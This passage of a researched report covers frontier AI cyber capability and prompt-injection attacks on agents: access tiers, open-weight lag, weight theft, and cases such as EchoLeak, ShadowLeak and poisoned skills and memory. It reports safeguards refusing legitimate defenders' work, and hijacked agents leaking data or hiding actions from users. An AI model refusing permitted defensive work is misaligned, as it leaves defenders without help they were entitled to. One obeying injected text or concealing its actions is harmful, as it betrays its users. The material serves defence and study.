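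Anthropic has relied less on a formal threshold for cyber risk. The 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for automated AI research, but promised only further assessment of cyber capability. In practice, it has restricted particular models, starting with Claude Mythos Preview. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it would first try new safeguards on a less capable model. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, later said the company had delayed a wide release planned for February 2026 by four months to build protections, according to *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026). In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview that blocks dual-use cyber work.

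The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework bases its threshold on how much a model helps people carry out high-impact attacks. It also has an earlier alert threshold, which Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed in 2025 without reaching the full threshold. OpenAI's Critical conditions depend on what a model can do alone. A model that greatly speeds up expert hackers but still needs them could therefore cross Google DeepMind's threshold without being Critical at OpenAI, although OpenAI's lower level, High, might cover it.

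All three companies rate their own models against thresholds they wrote. Outside testers such as AISI and Irregular can dispute a rating, but they usually depend on the developer for access to the models.

### One request with two purposes

Suppose someone gives a model the code of a login system and asks it to confirm whether anyone could exploit a possible flaw in how the system checks passwords.

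A security team with 500 reported flaws and time to fix 20 needs to know which ones are real. It has good reason to ask a model for a working exploit, which is the most convincing confirmation, but an attacker wants the same thing. If the software is open-source, both have the code, so having it doesn't distinguish one from the other. A user's claim to be authorised to test the software doesn't help much either, since the GTG-1002 operators told Anthropic's agent something similar.

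Cycode, a security company in Anthropic's verification programme, explains that Anthropic separates prohibited uses from high-risk dual-use work. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, have little or no defensive purpose, and Anthropic blocks them for everyone. It blocks dual-use work, such as exploiting a vulnerability, by default but can allow it for verified users. The login request is dual-use work.

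Developers train models to refuse some such requests. They also run classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers and can stop an exchange even if the model would have complied. Some of OpenAI's classifiers examine the model's internal activity as well as its text. OpenAI also looks for patterns of abuse across an account's past conversations, which can reveal an attacker who has split one job into many innocent-looking questions. It makes the model behave more strictly for accounts it considers risky.

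None of these layers can distinguish an attacker from a defender when both send the same prompt from accounts with no history. A filter that checks only the prompt has to block both or allow both. Monitoring helps once an account has a record, but by then the attacker may already have the exploit.

### The cost of each mistake

Let p be the chance that the person asking is an attacker, A the harm from helping an attacker, and R the harm from refusing a defender. Refusal does less expected harm when:

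p × A > (1 − p) × R, or equivalently p > R / (A + R)

If helping an attacker costs $1 million on average and refusing a defender costs $10,000, the provider should refuse a request whenever the probability that it comes from an attacker is above about 1%. If 2% of anonymous people who ask for an exploit are attackers, the provider should refuse them all, even though 98% are defenders. If only 0.1% of the people who pass an identity check are attackers, the provider should approve the same request from them. The best policy therefore depends on who is asking at least as much as on the wording of the request.

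The figures are invented, and nobody can measure A or R precisely, but real cases show how much they vary. A refusal does far more harm in an emergency. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, the safeguards on advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, misclassified its analysis of the attack as an attack. Its investigators used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports a smaller case in which its writer asked Anthropic's coding agent to explain a worm (a self-spreading malicious program) that was targeting the agent's users. The agent refused and linked to the verification programme.

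Before launching Astra, OpenAI warned that its safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including long-running ones with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. It said it expected the safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted.

False approvals are harder to count because a careful attacker doesn't disclose the result. In the GTG-1002 campaign, false approvals contributed to a few successful intrusions. A closed model's refusal prevents little harm if a free open-weight model would write the same exploit, so a provider should relax its older restrictions as open-weight models catch up.

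### Vetted defenders and tiers of access

Glasswing was the simplest form of vetted access, since Anthropic chose the members. They could use Mythos Preview to search source code, examine programs without available source code, and run test attacks on their systems. After Anthropic's free credits ran out, members paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, so a scan that read 10 million tokens and wrote one million cost $375. Members were to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

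In October 2026 Anthropic replaced its single level of verified access with three tiers: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Glasswing members moved to the Specialized tier. Independent researchers, open-source maintainers and individual bug hunters can apply for Defense Access, while organisations on Anthropic's enterprise plan or API can apply for any tier.

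OpenAI's programme for defenders, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved users the company's general models without the classifiers that screen cyber requests. OpenAI recommends it for most defensive work, such as searching code for flaws, analysing malicious software and checking patches. Daybreak Red gives access to models OpenAI has trained specifically for security work, including confirming that a flaw is exploitable.

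OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each arrangement completed a set of advanced requests, such as building an exploit chain or bypassing a login.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

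Removing the classifiers made almost no difference, so nearly all of Sol's refusals on these requests came from its training. A Blue member who asks the model to prove that the login flaw is exploitable may therefore still get a refusal. The test covers only the most sensitive requests, and Blue may make much more difference to everyday work. OpenAI designed the test itself, and it measures whether a model responds, not whether the exploit works.

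Before approving applicants, OpenAI checks their identity and requires legal statements about how they will use the model. It monitors use afterwards and since 1 September has required individual members to log in with a hardware security key, a physical device, so that a stolen password alone is not enough. However, Justicz, who found the Ubuntu flaw through Daybreak Blue, told Fernholz that he had only had to upload a photo of his driving licence. A licence doesn't show what an applicant intends to do, though an attacker who has given a real name is easier to trace.

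Developers can also give defenders a model's results without giving them the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanner that runs Mythos 5 on a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer cannot ask for an exploit, and a person must approve every patch. OpenAI similarly lets security firms such as CrowdStrike and Accenture use its restricted models on behalf of clients. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says that access stays with the approved firm. For the login request, a customer could learn that the flaw is real and receive a patch without handling an exploit. This approach suits an organisation that wants its software repaired, but not a researcher who needs to study a new kind of attack.

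### Why restriction only buys time

All these measures depend on the developer's control of the model, but other developers also make capable models, and some publish the weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that two recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

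The estimated gap between open-weight and closed models depends on the kind of test. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from February. On the simulated networks, it performed closer to Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI considers the network comparison weaker evidence because there were fewer networks than tasks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

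AISI calls the gap preparation time for defenders, but it is short compared with the time repairs take. PHP's maintainers took 71 days to release their fix, more than half of a four-month lead, and owners still had to install it.

A joint British and American assessment in July 2026 tested Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, and completed an average of 17 steps in the cyber range The Last Ones, compared with 11. Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February, had averaged 16 steps in AISI's earlier test, so Kimi K3 was about five months behind closed models on this range. It was further behind at writing exploits, since it never achieved full control of a target on ExploitBench. The two institutes called their results preliminary, and they based Kimi K3's overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone.

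The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, whereas Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The comparison therefore overstates the closed models' advantage for an ordinary attacker, who faces refusals from them. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model in AISI's study, sometimes refused but complied when AISI repeated the request a few times. Cost is no obstacle either, since a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

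Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Developers can't recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, and anyone with the weights can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. With a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would have arrived between August and November 2026, but AISI warned that its estimate of the lag doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat Mythos Preview's jump in capability.

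Abilities can also spread through distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the "student", on the answers of another, the "teacher". eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale. The student may learn the teacher's skills without its safeguards. Refusing harmful requests doesn't fully prevent this, because a student may learn skills useful for attack from harmless answers about code.

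A teacher model's hidden reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes before an answer, is especially useful for training a student model. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that simulated attackers recovered this reasoning in 54% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Even when the reasoning is protected, anyone with an account can still save the answers.

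### Protecting the weights

A thief who copied the weights of a restricted model would get the latest capabilities immediately. The developer's classifiers, account checks and monitoring run on its own servers, so none of them would apply to the copy. The thief could then remove the model's refusals with further training.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND, identified 38 ways to steal weights and proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a developer's protections should stop.

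| Level | Attackers |
| --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | The most capable state organisations in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable state organisations when the theft is a top priority |

RAND thought that SL5 would take years to reach and would probably require government help. The levels can be used to compare a developer's protection with the attackers it should expect. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended security of roughly SL2 for a model at its cyber threshold. Anthropic's 2025 standard for its most capable models aimed to stop most outside attackers but excluded state programmes that specifically target the company. A model that could give a state new ways into hardened systems is an obvious target for such a programme, so these commitments fell well short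 of the protection it would need.

In August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, it committed to isolated test environments, tighter limits on network and tool access, stronger protection and encryption of model weights, and more monitoring. These measures are sensible, but the announcement did not specify which attackers they are meant to stop, so outsiders can't place them on RAND's scale.

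Limiting the speed of outgoing network traffic is unusually effective against the theft of model weights because the files are so large. Woodward and Rogoyski put Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, copying a model of that size takes about 37 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but about 26 days at 10 megabits per second. Anthropic adopted such limits in 2025, though they do little to stop someone who can carry the weights out on a disk.

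Insiders are a practical concern. The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that five people familiar with the company described controls so lax that outsiders could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. Anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see technical details of many projects. In October 2026 American prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The reports concern code and confidential discussions, and do not allege that anyone stole model weights. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security programme is working. According to one of the newspaper's sources, the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

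### The dispute over access

Many defenders think the restrictions are too tight. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports high refusal rates across the leading models. Justicz thinks OpenAI recently weakened Daybreak Blue, and other security professionals complain that attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. This complaint is strongest for work that an open-weight model can do, because refusing to help defenders with it doesn't stop attackers, and weaker for exploits that only the newest closed models can write.

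In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. They accepted that such models carry risks but argued that defenders need abilities comparable to attackers'. The signatories have a commercial interest (NVIDIA, for example, sells the chips that run these models), but Hugging Face's experience supports their argument. Those who want tighter limits reply that no provider can monitor or withdraw an open-weight model. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on such models are "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them. Both sides are partly right, so the timing of a release matters a great deal. Publishing weights is much less dangerous once defenders have had time to fix the vulnerabilities the model can find.

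Small organisations have a different complaint, about who gets access. The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026) says the first 50 or so Glasswing partners were mostly American companies. The 150 that joined in June included power, water and healthcare organisations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI now help decide which defenders get the best tools, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that this gives them a new kind of power over the security industry.

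OpenAI has since approved about 2,000 organisations for Daybreak, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* notes that the company's $1 billion programme for frontline defenders provides credits, access and training but no cash. Credits are of limited use to a utility with nobody to act on the model's findings, which might gain more from a security firm that uses the restricted model on its behalf.

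Countries outside the United States can lose access altogether. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the US. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone on 12 June. MeriTalk reports that on 27 June the government let some American operators of critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, and Anthropic promised new classifiers to block harmful cyber requests. Allied governments and companies were without access for nearly three weeks and had no legal remedy.

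Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that countries without their own frontier developers should negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models as a fallback. OpenAI has partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and EU institutions, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026), but these don't bind the American government. An open-weight model on a country's own computers is harder to take away, though it will usually be some months behind the frontier.

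Even a country with access to Mythos may hesitate to use it. India's cyber emergency agency, CERT-In, has received the model but tests it only on small datasets because it doesn't want to send sensitive government information to another company's servers, according to The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*. The newspaper also cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was helping America's National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive operations, which would give other governments another reason for caution. American agencies have an easier choice because on 1 December 2026 Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available to verified public-sector security teams in the US through AWS GovCloud, an Amazon cloud service for sensitive government work, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

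## How connecting agents to tools and data widens the attack surface

Even if a developer keeps its best model away from an attacker, the attacker may be able to hijack an agent that someone else is running. Every connection to email, files or business software adds to the agent's attack surface, the set of points where an attacker can put something into a system or get something out.

### Instructions and data in one stream

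When someone asks an assistant to summarise an email, the software around the model joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the email into a single text. It turns that text into tokens, and the model predicts the next token. Labels may mark where the email starts and ends, but the labels are tokens too. Training teaches the model to give the developer's instructions more weight than an email, but nothing in the model's workings guarantees that it always will.

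In 2022, the software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" for attacks on this weakness. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) distinguishes it from jailbreaking, where the user is the attacker. The cases that matter most here are indirect prompt injections, where the malicious text arrives in something the agent reads and the user is the victim. NIST also uses the term "agent hijacking" for these attacks.

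Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. A poorly written website might look up a customer by pasting whatever the visitor types into an SQL command. If the visitor types more SQL instead of a name, the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder for the name and sends the name separately. The database then treats whatever fills the placeholder as a name, even if it looks like a command.

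The similarity between prompt injection and SQL injection misleads people, according to David C, a technical director at the NCSC, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the agency published in December 2025. He had noticed that experienced web security staff expected the two to have similar fixes. But a language model has no separate place for data. Developers can train it to favour instructions over data or highlight which part is data, but the underlying technology doesn't make that distinction. He therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully eliminated. OpenAI said much the same that month, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

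David C's argument is about guarantees, so developers can still make attacks succeed much less often, and they have done so since he wrote. He also warns that companies are now adding generative AI to most of their applications in the same way that websites once adopted databases. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when databases were already a core part of many websites and few sites had protected themselves, and it took a decade of breaches to change developers' habits.

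### Borrowed permissions

Suppose the assistant that was tricked by an email into sending out the salary spreadsheet works for a wholesale company. It reads incoming email, searches company files and sends messages. This time the email comes from an outsider nobody at the company knows.

The file server would reject a request from the outsider, who has no account at the company, but it sends the spreadsheet to the assistant, which is an authorised user. The mail server then sends the assistant's reply because the assistant has permission to send mail. The outsider gets the salaries even though every access check worked as intended.

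Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem: someone with few privileges gets a program with more privileges to act for them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns customers that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised. In ordinary software, a developer can fix the problem by having the program pass on the requester's identity, so that the file server can check that person's rights. The assistant can't do this reliably because it may mistake the outsider's text for its user's request. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" for this reason. He advises designers to ask what would happen if an attacker had direct access to every tool the model can use. At the wholesale company, that attacker could search the company's files and send email from its mailbox.

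An attacker can do damage without stealing anything. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Text in a marketing message makes the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user sees a normal summary and misses the deadline.

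### Three conditions for data theft

Willison identifies three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The wholesale company's assistant meets all three. Removing any one prevents the theft, but each is there because it makes the assistant useful.

| Condition removed | What the company loses | What an attacker could still do |
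| --- | --- | --- |
| Private data | The assistant can't look up prices or past orders, so it can answer only general questions | Make it send false replies in the company's name |
| Untrusted content | It ignores new customers and reads mail only from approved senders | Write from an approved sender's hijacked account |
| A way to send data out | An employee has to check and send every reply | Make it hide a message or mislead the employee |

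The third option is probably the cheapest for this company. If the assistant drafts 200 replies a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, staff spend 100 minutes a day checking them, and the company keeps most of the benefit. But an employee who has approved 150 harmless drafts may not read the next one carefully.

Some of the ways an agent can leak data are also easy to miss. An agent that can't send email may still be able to load a web page or an image from another server, and the request can carry stolen data.

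### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found such a route in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's email and documents. They called the attack EchoLeak. The attacker only had to send one email to an employee, who did not have to click on anything (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*, 2025). When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents and follow the email's instructions. It then put confidential information into its answer in a form that made the employee's software send it to the attacker.

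Copilot couldn't send emails on its own, so a company might have thought that the third condition was missing. Several defences had to fail for the data to get out:

- A classifier meant to detect injected instructions missed them because the email read like a normal business request.
- A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers did not recognise one way of writing them.
- The software loaded images automatically, and its list of approved sites included a Microsoft service that would fetch material from elsewhere.

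Only the classifier's failure involved the difficulty of separating instructions from data. The other failures were fairly ordinary web security flaws, so Microsoft could close the leak without solving prompt injection. It fixed the leak on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June, and customers did not have to do anything.

Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which prompt injection caused data theft from a production AI system. Researchers took the data in a controlled test, and Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against its customers.

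Researchers found a similar weakness, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. If a user had connected the agent to Gmail, hidden text in an email could make it search the inbox and send what it found to an outside website. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the agent sent the data from the AI service's servers, so the user's employer might see no trace of the theft on its own computers. The researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August. There is no public evidence of victims here either.

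Willison lists well over a dozen products in which researchers have demonstrated attacks of this kind since 2023. Vendors fixed almost all of these flaws quickly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. Each fix protects one product, but it doesn't help a company that builds its own agent from several suppliers' tools.

### Connectors, plug-ins and skills

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect AI models to tools and data. It lets the wholesale company add connectors for a customer database, web search and a calendar without writing much software. The database holds private data, web search brings in pages anyone could have written, and the calendar can send invitations to outsiders. Together the three connectors meet all of Willison's conditions, even though each supplier could test its own and find nothing wrong.

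A single connector can also meet all three conditions. The MCP connector from GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, could read private code, read public bug reports that anyone can write, and publish proposed changes. Willison describes how researchers showed in 2025 that a malicious bug report could lead an agent to copy private material into a public proposal.

Plug-ins bring in other people's software as well as their text. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that any extension in a user's browser could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Claude for Chrome had nine built-in tasks that started when the user clicked, but it didn't check that a person had clicked, so another extension could fake the click. Manifold Security, which found the flaw, rated it high severity, or critical if the user had told the agent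 to act without asking. The flaw made the agent a confused deputy without any prompt injection, and better training would not have helped because no text had to mislead the model.

Skills are packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of job, such as preparing invoices. An attacker who sends a malicious email has to get the agent to mistake data for instructions, but a malicious skill needs no such trick because the agent is supposed to follow what it contains. Installing a stranger's skill is therefore more like installing their program than opening their document. A defence that separates instructions from data doesn't help, because the company has installed the attacker's text as trusted instructions.

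### Memory, credentials and other agents

Many assistants save notes for later sessions. If injected text gets into those notes, it can affect the assistant's work long after someone has deleted the email that carried it. For example, a false note about a supplier's bank details might do nothing for a month and then misdirect a payment. An investigator who looked only at messages from the day of the payment would not find the cause. Constantin includes poisoned memory among four attacks on agents that separate research teams published within about ten days in July 2026.

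An attacker who steals credentials through an agent can reach systems beyond the tools that the company meant to connect. In 2025, the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Antigravity, Google's programming tool, using a web page disguised as a technical guide. According to Willison, hidden text on the page led the agent to collect credentials and code from the user's files and send them to a malicious site. Anyone with those credentials could then have logged in to other systems without the agent.

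Agents also pick up more credentials than they need. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a coding assistant whose instructions directed it to one access token in a file that also held production passwords and a login for the human resources system. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, each time sending the contents to an outside AI service. No attacker was involved, but anyone who had hijacked one of those sessions would have found the passwords in the agent's working text. The account comes from NordLayer, a security company whose monitoring product recorded the sessions.

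Finally, one agent may pass an attack to another. The wholesale company might try to protect itself by having one agent read email and a second, which never sees the email, search the files. This separation doesn't help if the first agent's summary repeats the outsider's request and the second agent acts on it. In the Antigravity attack, the main agent sent the data out through a second agent that controlled a browser. Dziemian and colleagues also cite 2024 research on text that spreads like a worm because each agent that reads it copies it into messages to others.

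Most of these cases are demonstrations by researchers and security companies, but Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing tools aimed at agents. Few thefts by this method have been publicly documented so far, though some may have gone unnoticed, since both EchoLeak and ShadowLeak could have left the victim with little sign of an attack.

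### How often attacks succeed

The largest public test of agent hijacking is a competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran with AI developers and the British and American government institutes. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against agents running on 13 models. An attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, also gave no sign of it in its final answer to the user. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

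Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called tools such as email or shopping services, at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for agents that operated a screen and 2.5% for coding agents. More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini as against Kimi. The developer's training methods seemed to matter more than capability.

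Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so they had an easier job than most real attackers. But they could not adapt to the agent's response and continue the attack over several turns.

Gray Swan, the company that hosted the competition, also runs benchmarks built from attacks like these. The figures below show how often at least one of 15 attacks succeeded. The first six come from a comparison Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, as reported by The Decoder and The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). The rest come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

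| Model | Success within 15 attacks | Published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | July |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | July |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | July |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | July |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | July |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | December |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | December |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight developer Moonshot) | 64.7% | December |
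| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (open-weight, Nvidia) | 94.3% | December |

The two sets may not use identical attacks, so small differences between their results mean little. But the gap between the best closed models and the two models at the bottom is far too large for differences in the attacks to explain. A company that runs an open-weight model to keep its data in-house may be accepting a much greater risk that an outsider's email will take control of the model.

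Results also depend heavily on the attacker. OpenAI has trained an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which it keeps for internal use. GPT-Red beat GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios copied from the public competition, while human attackers had succeeded in only a small share, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). OpenAI then trained its newer models to resist GPT-Red, and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. In the July comparison, attackers succeeded against the same model 20% of the time within 15 tries. If the tries were independent, that implies a success rate of about 1.5% per try, or 30 times OpenAI's figure. OpenAI's test used direct injections and the July comparison used indirect ones, but OpenAI was also testing the model against the attacker it had been trained to resist.

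The type of document matters as well. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections hidden in documents that models used to write compliance paperwork. On average, attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% against the much older GPT-4o, and more than 80% against each of three small open-weight models. Sonnet 5 resisted four kinds of attack at least 95% of the time, so at least one other kind must have worked much more often. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 40 tasks, attackers compromised an average of 19.6% of runs across the models tested. No model openly refused the injected request in more than 1% of runs, so users can't count on a warning.

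A company choosing a model may struggle to compare developers' own figures. VentureBeat compared what developers had published by mid-2026 and found that Anthropic reported tests for four kinds of agent, OpenAI gave one score for one kind, and Google published no injection results. Google's strong results in December are known only because an outside company ran the tests.

### Why a low success rate is not safety

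An attacker who fails can send another email. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is about 87%.

| Success rate per attempt | 15 attempts | 200 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05% | 0.7% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.2% | 3% | 33% | 86% |
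| 1% | 14% | 87% | Almost 100% |

Real attempts aren't fully independent. Single attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, so at least one of 15 independent attempts should have succeeded about 3% of the time, but the measured figure was 2.0%. On some tasks, probably none of the attacks in the set work, even when repeated. The formula can therefore overstate the danger from an attacker who keeps sending similar emails.

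It can also understate the danger, because attackers can buy access to the same assistant, practise until they find a wording that works, and only then write to the company. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, and at least half worked again even on the Claude and GPT models, which were among the hardest to fool. If each email has a 50% chance of working, three emails give an 88% chance of at least one success, about the same as 200 emails at 1% each. The victim would not see a long series of failed attempts, one of the signs David C suggests monitoring for.

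Attackers can also reuse a successful prompt wording against other models. The attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against the other models in the competition. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, but participants eventually succeeded against it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds.

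The acceptable failure rate depends on what one successful attack lets the attacker do. A company can tolerate a 1% failure rate if a hijacked reply can contain only a price list, but that rate is much too high if the reply can contain any file on the server.

### Training and filtering

Some defences are meant to stop the model from following injected text. Developers train models on attacks and reward them for completing the user's original task anyway. They also add classifiers that look for injected instructions before the model reads them or check the model's actions before they take effect.

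Usefully, these defences leave the assistant's abilities almost untouched. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI says that training its models against GPT-Red did not reduce their general performance or make them refuse more legitimate requests. The training also covers attacks with practical consequences. GPT-Red had hijacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, cutting the price of one item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order.

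Anthropic's "auto mode" combines two filters, one for incoming text and one for risky actions. The Decoder reports that in tests of agents that use a browser, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without auto mode and in none of 129 scenarios with it. If the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the true success rate with auto mode could still be as high as about 2.3%. Willison notes that Anthropic made auto mode the default in its coding agent for several subscription plans.

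Dziemian and colleagues point out that adaptive attackers, who change their methods to suit a defence, have defeated many published filters, including some reported to have let no attacks through. David C advises particular caution about filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. Willison is suspicious of products claimed to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security. He is right when an attacker can try again, but a filter is still worth having if it cuts attackers' success rate from 1% to 0.05%, as long as the company doesn't use it to justify giving the assistant access to everything.

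### Designs that limit the damage

The other group of defences is designed on the assumption that injected text will sometimes fool the model, and uses ordinary software to limit the consequences. David C recommends this approach, and Dziemian and colleagues reached the same conclusion from their competition.

David C quotes a simple version from an online discussion between Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. While the wholesale company's assistant is reading an outsider's email, it could open only files that the outsider may see, such as a public catalogue. It could not open the salary spreadsheet, but it also could not look up a returning client's agreed discount unless the company had a reliable way to identify the client.

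A 2025 paper on design patterns by Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describes several less drastic arrangements. They share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with serious consequences. The assistant could use some of them as follows:

- Fixed menu: the model may only choose from approved actions, such as "send the current price list" or "pass to the sales team". An attacker can at worst cause the wrong choice, but the assistant can't deal with unusual requests.
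- Plan first: the model decides on its steps before it reads the email and can't add any afterwards. An attacker may corrupt the content of a reply but can't add a search for salaries.
- Separate readers: a separate copy of the model reads each email and returns only a short answer in a fixed format, such as "order", "complaint" or "other". A malicious email then can't affect how the assistant handles the rest of the inbox.

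CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich also published in 2025, develops the idea of planning first. It uses two models. Suppose an employee writes, "Send Ms Okafor the price list she asked for." The first model receives only this request and writes a short program: find her latest email, extract the product name, find the price list for that product, and send it to her address. The second model extracts the product name from the email but has no tools. If the email contains an instruction to send the salary spreadsheet, the second model may return a wrong product name, but it can't add a step to the program.

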